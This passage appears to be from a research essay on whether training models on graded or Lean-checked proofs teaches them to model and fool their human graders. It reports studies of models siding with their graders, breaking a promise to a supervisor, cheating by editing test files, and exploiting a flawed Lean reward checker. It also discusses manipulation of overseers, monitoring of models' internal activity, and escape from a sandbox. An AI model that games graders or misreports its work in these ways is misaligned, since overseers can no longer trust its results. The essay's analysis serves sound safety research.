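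Knowledge of which errors graders miss is more worrying. Training on grades rewards this knowledge under the conditions described earlier, mainly on hard problems. But a model can have it without representing a reader. It may have learned to write "by symmetry" at a certain kind of obstacle because proofs with that phrase scored well. Such habits reflect what graders miss and can get a wrong proof past a reader, but they don't help the model hide its intentions or persuade someone to let it out of a sandbox. Some would also work only on the grading model used in training, which has blind spots that people don't share.

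Training on proof grades does very little to teach a model how people think in general. The grader reads a finished proof and returns a number. The model isn't shown what the grader hopes or fears, and knowing would barely help it, since the same proof would get about the same grade. If a phrase like "it is well known that" made graders skip a step, training would reward the phrase, but the model could learn to use it without learning why people defer to it. This could change if mathematicians graded conversations instead, because a model that answers a doubtful reader's questions can get higher grades by working out what that reader believes.

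In the conversation that Bensinger published, Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, began with a similar view. He argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, and much less on who provides the feedback. A system that sells things has to understand customers, while one that does physics mostly has to understand physics, even if people grade its work. He later accepted that although feedback on results can be nearly independent of people, feedback on how a system reached them probably can't be, because nobody has a way to judge reasoning without human judgment. For a physics system, he guessed that judging the reasoning would multiply the information about people by ten, but said he had made the number up.

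When developers moved from checking final answers to grading proofs, the training signal began to carry more information about the graders. Checking whether an answer is 42 reveals almost nothing about the checker, whereas a grade on three pages of argument reflects many small judgments about what needs explaining. Even if this information increased tenfold, the total may still be small, and most of the increase probably concerns standards of proof. A written proof also doesn't record how the model found it, so graders who read only the proof put less direct pressure on the model's private reasoning.

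### Modelling people and manipulating them

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a system with accurate models of people is close to one that uses those models to manipulate people. Developers trying to build the first might produce the second through a bug or a misunderstanding. A good model of people would help a system predict which mistakes they will make, which loopholes they will overlook and how they will respond to its actions.

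By 2021 Garrabrant had a more specific idea of what "close" meant, and he told Shah that the two are hard to tell apart from outside. He thought that with twenty years of serious work, researchers might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but he saw no hope of distinguishing a system trying to manipulate its overseer from one modelling its overseer for legitimate reasons. Shah was much more optimistic about oversight, but he agreed that it gets harder as the intended behaviour gets closer to manipulation.

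Even harmless knowledge about standards of proof complicates the inspection that STEM AI relies on. If the model never had a reason to represent people, any sign that it was doing so would be a warning. But a model that writes proofs for readers constantly has good reason to represent them. It may be predicting whether the reader will follow a step without an explanation, as any considerate author does, or whether the reader will notice that the step fails. These predictions are very similar, and an inspector who can detect that the model is representing a reader may be unable to tell which one it is making.

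### Models that have already read about people

The language models that now write proofs learned from human writing before anyone graded them, and Kumar and Garrabrant expected that kind of training to produce models of people. They thought a system trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop them. One could therefore object that training on grades can't reintroduce models of people, because the language models never lost them.

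The objection seems right about general knowledge of people. A model that has read novels, court transcripts and advice for salespeople won't learn much more about persuasion from grades on proofs of inequalities. The objection is less convincing about the errors that graders miss. Coaches and graders have written about common mistakes, but no book lists the false steps that a particular grading model accepts, and the model being trained can learn those from its rewards.

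Training can also change how a model uses knowledge it already has. A model may have learned from human writing that people skim long calculations, without this affecting its proofs. Training will reinforce using that knowledge to bury gaps in long calculations if such proofs score well, or to break up long calculations so that people can check them if those proofs score better. A model that starts with a good understanding of readers may need fewer rewards to learn either habit, so the grader's quality matters more for it than for a model that knows nothing about people.

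Starting without human writing would remove most of this knowledge, but not all. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles contain information about the people who designed them. For example, a model trained only on olympiad problems could learn that every problem has a reasonably short solution, and that an odd-looking condition is there because the solution needs it. This is knowledge about problem setters, and the model would acquire it no matter who or what checked the proofs. It is hard to see how the model could use this knowledge to trick anyone.

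### Models that side with the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that training changes how models use what they know. The study, by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. This is hard to measure because graders usually reward what developers want, so a model that tries to please the grader usually does the same things as one that tries to do the task well.

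The researchers separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one style of programming and users prefer another. A second copy read documents in which the preferences were the other way round. If f is one of the styles, the measure is

gap = (how often the model uses f when the grader prefers f and users don't) − (how often it uses f when users prefer f and the grader doesn't)

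A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preferences. The documents had to cover both parties, because a model that had read only about the grader's preferences might reasonably infer that users share them. The researchers also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional European laws.

To check the method, they trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and tested whether the gap identified whom each model was trained to please. It mostly did, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

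They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. This increase was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain in the other two. The gap changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership, so becoming more responsive to whatever they read doesn't fully explain the later versions' behavior.

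Another test measured honesty instead of programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then couldn't complete its task without breaking the promise. After reading documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, a late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time. When the documents reversed these preferences, it did so 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version had broken the promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to do that. The test showed that it would mostly keep its promise if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The documents also changed the late version's behavior much more than the early one's in a test that tempted models to falsify a report.

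Models that had learned to cheat showed a similar pattern. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks until they passed by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points for the original GPT-OSS-120B to 86 for the version that cheated, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

These results make it more plausible that a proof-writing model would use information about its graders, but they don't show that it does. The main experiments used programming tasks, mostly short ones, and the o3 results come from one training run. The invented documents also described what the grader rewards, whereas a proof-writing model would have to discover for itself which errors graders miss. The study didn't test whether models learn this through training.

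A model can try to satisfy its grader without modelling people. In programming, the grader is often a script that runs tests, and a model can predict the script's results without knowing anything about people. Predicting the grader involves modelling people only to the extent that developers have fitted the grader to human judgment, as DeepSeek did with its verifier. A proof-writing model can also exploit a faulty grader without seeking reward, like the boat-racing program that spun in circles.

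Researchers could adapt the method to proofs quite easily. One copy of a proof writer would read that graders give full marks to an unjustified "without loss of generality" and that mathematicians want a justification. A second copy would read the same thing with the two groups' preferences swapped. If the first copy left out justifications much more often than the second, it would be putting the graders' preferences ahead of the mathematicians'. Running the same test before and after training on grades would show whether the training changed this behavior. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

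The study also cites reports from Anthropic that models represent their graders internally. In about 5% of the training attempts that Anthropic sampled from Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of being graded, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Developers of STEM AI may therefore be able to detect when a model is thinking about its grader, but the model's written output may not show it.

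### Would it be better to avoid human models?

Shah objects to avoiding human models mainly because it would rule out human oversight of how a system thinks. In a comment below the transcript on Bensinger's page, Shah explains that a system under such oversight is likely to learn about people in order to satisfy it. He thinks the oversight could make systems much safer, so giving it up would be a bad trade. Proofs present a small example of the same choice. A developer who checked only final answers would reveal less to the system about human readers, but would lose any check on the reasoning.

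Garrabrant replied that a system that has to discover how to reason without learning from people may reason in ways that nobody understands, while one that learns from people may become impossible to police for manipulation. He wasn't sure which risk was greater and wanted researchers to work on both, but he considered avoiding human models much more neglected. Shah thought that STEM AI might well be the safer choice for systems somewhat smarter than people, but found it much scarier for systems far beyond that. A system with goals of its own would have reason to learn about the people around it, and a sufficiently intelligent one could learn quickly, so its initial ignorance wouldn't protect people for long.

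Another objection is that avoiding human models sacrifices too much performance. According to one reply to the 2019 essay, an AI system could do a huge number of things, and each piece of information about what people want can be treated as halving the possibilities, so twenty pieces would narrow a million possibilities down to about one. On this argument, the most useful systems will have the most information of this kind, and will therefore understand people well. Developers who withhold it will build less useful systems, which they would probably not accept while their competitors use the information.

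Mathematics probably loses less than most subjects when a system doesn't model people. A precisely stated theorem already defines success, so a system needs little further information about people to prove it. It needs more to choose theorems that people care about and to explain the proofs. The larger loss may come earlier, in learning to reason at all. Shah agreed that AI could do superhuman scientific work without modelling people, and gave the protein-folding system AlphaFold as an example. But he would bet against anyone training a general scientific reasoner that way, because learning to reason from people is so much easier. DeepSeekMath-V2 and QED-Nano both learned to reason from people.

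A less drastic option is to let a model learn from people but hide some facts about them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considered this in 2021. He worried that a model trained to answer questions might learn to say what a human would say instead of what it knows to be true. If it knew too little about people and its own training to predict a human's answer, honest answers might be easier to learn. He decided not to rely on the idea because human artefacts of all kinds reveal how people think, so some information would leak, and because a safety method that depends on hiding a fixed set of facts gets weaker as the system improves. He preferred methods that would work even if the model understood people and its training well.

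DeepSeek put the grading rules in the proof writer's instructions rather than hiding them. Hiding them might not have achieved much, because every reward reveals a little about the process that produced it, and a model receives a great many rewards in training. Christiano was somewhat more hopeful about adding other AI systems to the training process to make it too complex to predict. For proofs, that might mean drawing each grade from a large and changing set of graders, which would help only with errors that some of them catch. An auditor is easier to hide than a grader, because developers can choose readers whose verdicts never enter training and can avoid auditing repeatedly until the model passes.

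## Can formal proof checking take the place of graders?

A formal checker can replace a grader in deciding whether an argument proves a given statement. Someone still has to decide whether the statement means what people intended, and developers often use a language model for this. Both tasks became harder in 2026, when the problems given to language models shifted from olympiad problems to research mathematics. Experts who read the results found that many proofs were wrong and that others were correct but answered a different question from the one intended.

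### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

In December 2025, Google DeepMind gave its Aletheia system 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. Aletheia works in ordinary prose. One part writes a solution, a verifier looks for faults, and a third part revises the solution, until the verifier approves it or the attempts run out. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that this process produced 212 solutions. Mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of them.

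| Mathematicians' verdict | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a question Erdős didn't intend | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, and for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

The verifier had approved all 137 flawed solutions. Excluding the problems with correct solutions and the 12 unclear cases leaves 625 problems, and the verifier approved a flawed solution on 22% of them. Part of the reason is that Aletheia keeps revising, which gives a wrong solution several chances to be approved. The underlying Gemini model was also substantially weaker than the version that followed in January. Nobody compared these solutions with ones from earlier in the model's training, so they can't show whether training had made its mistakes more convincing.

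In a companion paper, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) found that the model could recognise faults it had missed while writing if it checked the finished solution separately from its working notes. They suggest that training may encourage the model to guess or bluff, or that a long train of thought makes a wrong solution look better supported than it is, but they don't say which explanation is right.

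The same paper reports that Aletheia tends to read ambiguous questions "in a way that is easiest to answer", even when an expert would see at once that nobody meant that. Feng and colleagues connect this with reward hacking, and training could plausibly produce it, since easy readings lead to more accepted answers. But Aletheia misread most of the 50 Erdős problems because nobody had told it which conventions the database used for technical terms with several valid meanings. In a few cases, the website or Erdős himself had left something out. Filtering also favours easy readings without any training, because they are most likely to yield a solution that the verifier approves.

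Experts disagreed about one of the more interesting solutions. At an important step, Aletheia had written that "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences" gave the result. Four mathematicians thought this was standard enough, but a fifth thought it was not rigorous enough, and they still disagreed after discussing it. Feng and colleagues used the solution from another run instead. With a formal checker, someone would have had to fill in the step.

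### The First Proof trials

First Proof is a series of tests run by academic mathematicians. They collect current research questions that somebody has answered without publishing the proof, so a model can't look it up. The organisers released the first ten questions in *First Proof* (2026) and kept the answers encrypted until a deadline.

They didn't grade that first batch. OpenAI considered six of its answers very likely to be right, but readers soon found a flaw in one. According to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, people chose some of its answers as the best of several attempts. Google DeepMind ran Aletheia twice and chose its own experts to judge the answers. Counting the better run for each question, Aletheia answered six of the ten questions and returned nothing for the other four. Most of the experts who read each answer accepted it, although two of the seven who read one answer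 did not.

For the second batch, in June, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026, *First Proof Second Batch*) recruited 30 experts to referee the 39 solutions, with at least two experts per solution, and did not tell them which system had written each one. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor corrections.

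The referees repeatedly complained in their reports that the solutions covered routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest steps, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments" or a citation to a paper that didn't contain the claimed result. One would expect roughly this from a model that had learned to satisfy hurried readers, but also from one that couldn't do the hardest steps and so could give details only for the parts it had worked out. The reports don't show which explanation is correct.

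The third batch, in October, gave the systems a reason to decline problems they couldn't solve. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that each submission received a score from −1 to 1 for correctness, with 0.5 or more counted as correct, and that an unanswered problem scored 0. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, an answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, so declining is better whenever p is below a half. Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined five problems and got three of the remaining five right.

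Other systems did much better overall. First Proof (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems by itself. ProofCouncil, an academic system that combines several models, solved nine, and at least one system solved each problem. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) explains that the referees marked correctness separately from writing and from credit to earlier work. The marks for writing were poor, and even ProofCouncil got a negative average for exposition on a third of its answers. Referees in this batch often found proofs correct but badly written, whereas one would expect better prose if training had mainly taught these systems to please readers.

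### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial results on 372 open problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, add that another 14 needed repairs, which they consider normal for research. They say 42% of the manuscripts have a complete Lean proof.

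The three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts (0.4%) don't give an error rate, because nobody can read hundreds of research papers in a day, and one of these is 199 pages long. First Proof needed 30 experts and two days of meetings to referee at most 45 short solutions that same week. At that rate, 722 manuscripts would take about 960 days of expert time.

The papers were also selected, since the model had attempted about 4,000 problems and OpenAI published only its apparent successes. Suppose OpenAI's checks had passed every correct result and just 2% of the failures. About 74 of the 372 results would then be wrong, and the first day might have looked much the same. Nothing suggests that the true figure was so high, and the Lean proofs protect a large part of the collection from this kind of error. But a low number of early withdrawals can't rule out such an error rate among the papers that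 people have to judge by reading.

The share of papers with Lean proofs also doesn't show how many of the other papers are right. A paper may lack a formal proof because the argument fails, or because it relies on theory that nobody has yet put into Lean. One 62-page paper concerns whether any algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions. It depends on two other new results from the same release, so its readers have to trust or check those as well.

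### What Lean guarantees

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions in the file and any axioms that the proof uses. Nobody has to search the proof for skipped cases, and its style can't affect the result. People still need to check that the formal statement and its definitions match the intended theorem, but these are usually much shorter than the proof. For example, the 199-page paper shows that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the spacing of the prime numbers, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. According to Leech and colleagues, the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's shared library, which leaves little room for a mismatch.

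Those few lines have to be right, though. The first section's false claim was that a²b + b²c + c²a ≥ ab² + bc² + ca² for all real numbers, and its proof assumed that a ≥ b ≥ c. If someone translating the claim into Lean puts that assumption into the statement, the theorem covers only numbers in that order, for which the inequality is true. Lean then correctly accepts the proof, but the theorem it has checked is not the original claim.

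Definitions can cause the same trouble. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 4 equals 0. A translator might restrict the claim to natural numbers and write that the left side minus the right side is at least 0. That statement is true for all a, b and c, including 0, 1 and 2, because no natural number is below zero. The translation looks fine to a reader who doesn't know the convention.

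Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. SiliconANGLE (2026) had made the same point in August about ten earlier Lean-proved results from OpenAI's Astra. Plenty of people will read nine lines about the zeta function, but it's less clear who will read the statements of several hundred lesser-known problems.

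Even a faithful formal translation doesn't help when the written problem misstates what its author meant. Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial problem from the Erdős database, but experts then discovered that Erdős had not written down the problem he intended. Joseph Myers, commenting on the Lean forum in February 2026, thought that having AI systems formalise their own work could help separate Aletheia's 137 flawed solutions from the 63 correct ones, but not judge whether those 63 had proved anything interesting. On those figures, a perfect formal check would have spared the mathematicians from reading about two-thirds of the candidates, but 50 of the remaining 63 would still have answered the wrong question.

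Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show whether the result is new either. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved several Erdős problems and Harmonic's system Aristotle formalised the proofs. One of the problems turned out to have appeared in a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team.

Finally, a correct proof may not help anyone understand the result. *Proving at Scale for Universal Algebra* (2026) reports on computer-generated formal proofs for 445 semigroups, which are simple algebraic structures given by a multiplication table. The median proof has 334 lines, and a person could read it. The longest has 333,557 lines, which is too many for anyone to read, and took Lean more than a day to process on one core.

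People tend to learn something when they check a proof by reading it. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), nine mathematicians verified the argument and rewrote it for human readers in a companion paper that appeared the same day. A Lean proof alone would have shown that the conjecture was false, but not why methods from a distant part of number theory worked. Mathematicians advising OpenAI seem to have had a similar point in mind in October, when they called the 722 papers "the beginning, not the completion" (quoted in Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026).

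### When a model judges the translation

Training a formal prover takes more formal problems than people can conveniently write. Developers therefore have models translate problems from prose, and other models judge the translations. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (LongCat team, 2026) describes an open model with 560 billion parameters that Meituan, a Chinese technology company, trained both to translate problems and to prove them. Lean first checks that a translation is grammatical. A language model then compares it with the original problem and rejects it if the meaning has changed. Only translations that pass both tests go into the training data.

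This brings back a grader with blind spots. It has less to do than one that marks whole proofs, since it only compares two short statements, but its mistakes matter more than their number suggests. Suppose 95% of the translations are faithful and 5% accidentally make the problem easy. If the prover can solve 2% of the faithful versions and 80% of the easy ones, then 1,000 translations yield 19 proofs of the intended statements and 40 of the easy ones. Lean would correctly accept all 59, but about two-thirds of them would prove the wrong statement. A grader that catches nine out of ten easy versions cuts the 40 to 4, which is still 17% of the accepted proofs.

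A model that is rewarded for both translating and proving could also learn to produce translations that are easy to prove. The proof would be flawless, but the translation would contain a persuasive error, a missing condition that the judge tends to overlook. The LongCat team don't report having seen this.

They found that some of the official formal statements in standard benchmarks fail to match their problems, and replaced those statements with their own model's translations. This was reasonable, but a model's judgment now also affects the test. LongCat-Flash-Prover's translation scores, which reach 100% on two of the seven benchmarks, likewise measure how often a translation passes checks by both Lean and a model acting as judge.

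### A formal reward that a model hacked

LongCat-Flash-Prover also exploited a fault in the formal checking itself. About 80 steps into reinforcement learning, the share of its proofs that earned reward jumped. The LongCat team found that many of these proofs were invalid. The software that decided which Lean files to reward didn't check enough of each file. The team fixed the software and resumed training from step 80. They then compared the model that had exploited the fault with the one from the repaired run on 1,024 training problems.

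| | Passed the old checker | Passed the repaired checker |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained with the old checker, step 100 | 97.6% | 27.9% |
| Model trained with the repaired checker, step 96 | 68.6% | 48.7% |

The old checker gave the hacking model a nearly perfect score, but 71% of the proofs it accepted from that model were invalid, and the model had fewer valid proofs than the one with the lower score. Repairing the reward reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, since 29% of the proofs the old checker accepted from the second model were also invalid. The second model may have already learned some of the hacking by step 80.

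A fault like this is in one respect worse than a reader's blind spot, because a program makes the same mistake every time, while a human reader who misses an unjustified appeal to symmetry once may catch it the next time. A trick that works once on the program may therefore work on almost any problem, and training can spread it within a few steps.

But the fault is far easier to repair. Once the team understood it, they could write a rule against it, apply the rule to every later proof and recheck old ones. The sudden jump also gave them a good reason to look. With prose, a jump in grades might be real progress, and experts would have to read hundreds of proofs to find out. Retrained graders also tend to have new weaknesses. A formal checker may have other faults too, so "valid" in the table means only that nobody has found a fault in the repaired check. Still, a repaired fault stays repaired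 unless later changes to the software reintroduce it.

### Are formal provers a kind of STEM AI?

When OpenAI announced a Lean prover in 2022, one participant in an online discussion called the work harmful and asked OpenAI to stop, because it would speed up the arrival of dangerous AI. Another replied that this was some of the best research on making AI more capable from a safety perspective, and pointed to STEM AI and to Kumar and Garrabrant's essay on human models. A third was unpersuaded, arguing that writing proofs is mathematically close to writing programs, so a good prover might soon help to build other AI systems. This commenter also thought the hard part of alignment was finding the right definitions and theorems, which a prover doesn't do.

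Formal rewards fit Hubinger's STEM AI proposal well because they carry no information about readers. A model can still learn from them where the checking software fails. That wouldn't help it deceive a person, but STEM AI is supposed to stay inside a software sandbox, and a habit of finding gaps in software could help it escape.

The provers themselves fit less well. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind used for the 2024 olympiad, combined reinforcement learning in Lean with a pretrained language model, and a version of Gemini translated problems for its training. LongCat-Flash-Prover began as a general-purpose model, and the LongCat team mixed conversation, coding and general knowledge into its later training so that it would keep its other abilities. It mostly did, scoring 79.2% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 80.5% for the team's general model. A model that can hold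 a conversation already knows a lot about people, regardless of how its proofs are checked.

The original AlphaGeometry (2024) comes closer to STEM AI. Its language model learned from geometry problems and proofs generated by a program, without any human proofs. It was very good at olympiad geometry and could do nothing else. Nobody seems to have built a prover for research mathematics this way, and it would be hard because most advanced mathematics exists only in prose that people wrote for each other.

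Developers also have little commercial reason to try. OpenAI disproved Erdős's conjecture on unit distances with a general-purpose model, and it had turned down a Lean version of the 2025 olympiad because it was working on general reasoning. Early in 2026, general models were still poor at Lean. Given 32 attempts per problem, Gemini 3 Pro proved 1.2% of a set of Putnam competition problems, compared with 28.9% for LongCat-Flash-Prover in its best mode. By October, OpenAI could supply complete Lean proofs for about two in five of its results. A company can now have both a general model and formal proofs, so only a concern for safety would lead it to give up the general model.

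The benefit of formal checking for current models is therefore narrower than the commenter in 2022 hoped. The models still know about people, but they can't learn from the reward for a proof which errors people miss, except through the translation.

### Combining readers and formal checks

Prose proofs are still easier to write and understand than formal ones, and they cover areas of mathematics that Lean's library doesn't. Developers could keep training models on graded prose and have a system formalise a random sample of the proofs the grader accepts. Formalisation tools are improving quickly. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of language models in formal mathematics, describes a system called LeanMarathon that formalised seven theorems from two papers on Erdős problems, leaving no gaps, in runs that its developers describe as autonomous.

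Formalising a small sample of accepted proofs could reveal a serious problem. If 10% of the accepted proofs are wrong and formalising them would expose the errors, checking 30 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one. If the developers use the results to correct the reward, the checks would resemble the audits in Moya and colleagues' digit-replacement experiment, where checking a quarter of the accepted answers was enough to rescue the training.

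Failed attempts at formalisation are hard to interpret. Suppose the developers try to formalise 200 accepted proofs. They succeed with 120, find a definite error in 10 and get stuck on 70. The share of wrong proofs could then be anywhere from 5% to 40%, depending on why they got stuck. Success can also be misleading, because a capable system may repair a gap as it translates. Lean would then confirm the theorem even though the prose proof deserves a low grade. To audit the grader, the developers need a formal version that follows the written argument step by step.

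Developers could avoid some of this by rewarding only proofs that Lean has accepted in full. Persuasive but wrong proofs would then get no reward, provided the theorem is stated correctly in Lean. But this would also push the model towards subjects where Lean's library is mature, such as number theory and combinatorics, and away from those where it isn't, because sound prose proofs in those subjects would get no reward.

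There is also a case for the opposite order, in which one model proves the theorem in Lean and another explains the proof to people. Readers' grades would train only the second model. That model might still learn to make a muddled explanation sound clear, but a reader fooled by the explanation would at least believe a true theorem.

For proofs that nobody can formalise yet, developers can keep some graders out of training. QED-Nano's developers did this to some extent by using one model to supply the rewards and another to mark the finished system. Using a second model costs very little, but models from different companies share many blind spots. Human referees are better, particularly if they don't know which system wrote a proof and the problems are new, as in First Proof.

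Such referees stay independent only while nobody trains on their judgments. First Proof publishes its referees' reports, which lets outsiders check the grading but also lets developers learn from them. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which proposes a format between prose and Lean, has turned First Proof's second batch into a test for models that grade proofs. Its researchers had to block the First Proof website during testing so that the models couldn't look up the referees' reports. They also kept only solutions on which the referees agreed. This makes the test's answers clearer but excludes the proofs that divided expert readers, where convincing mistakes are most likely.
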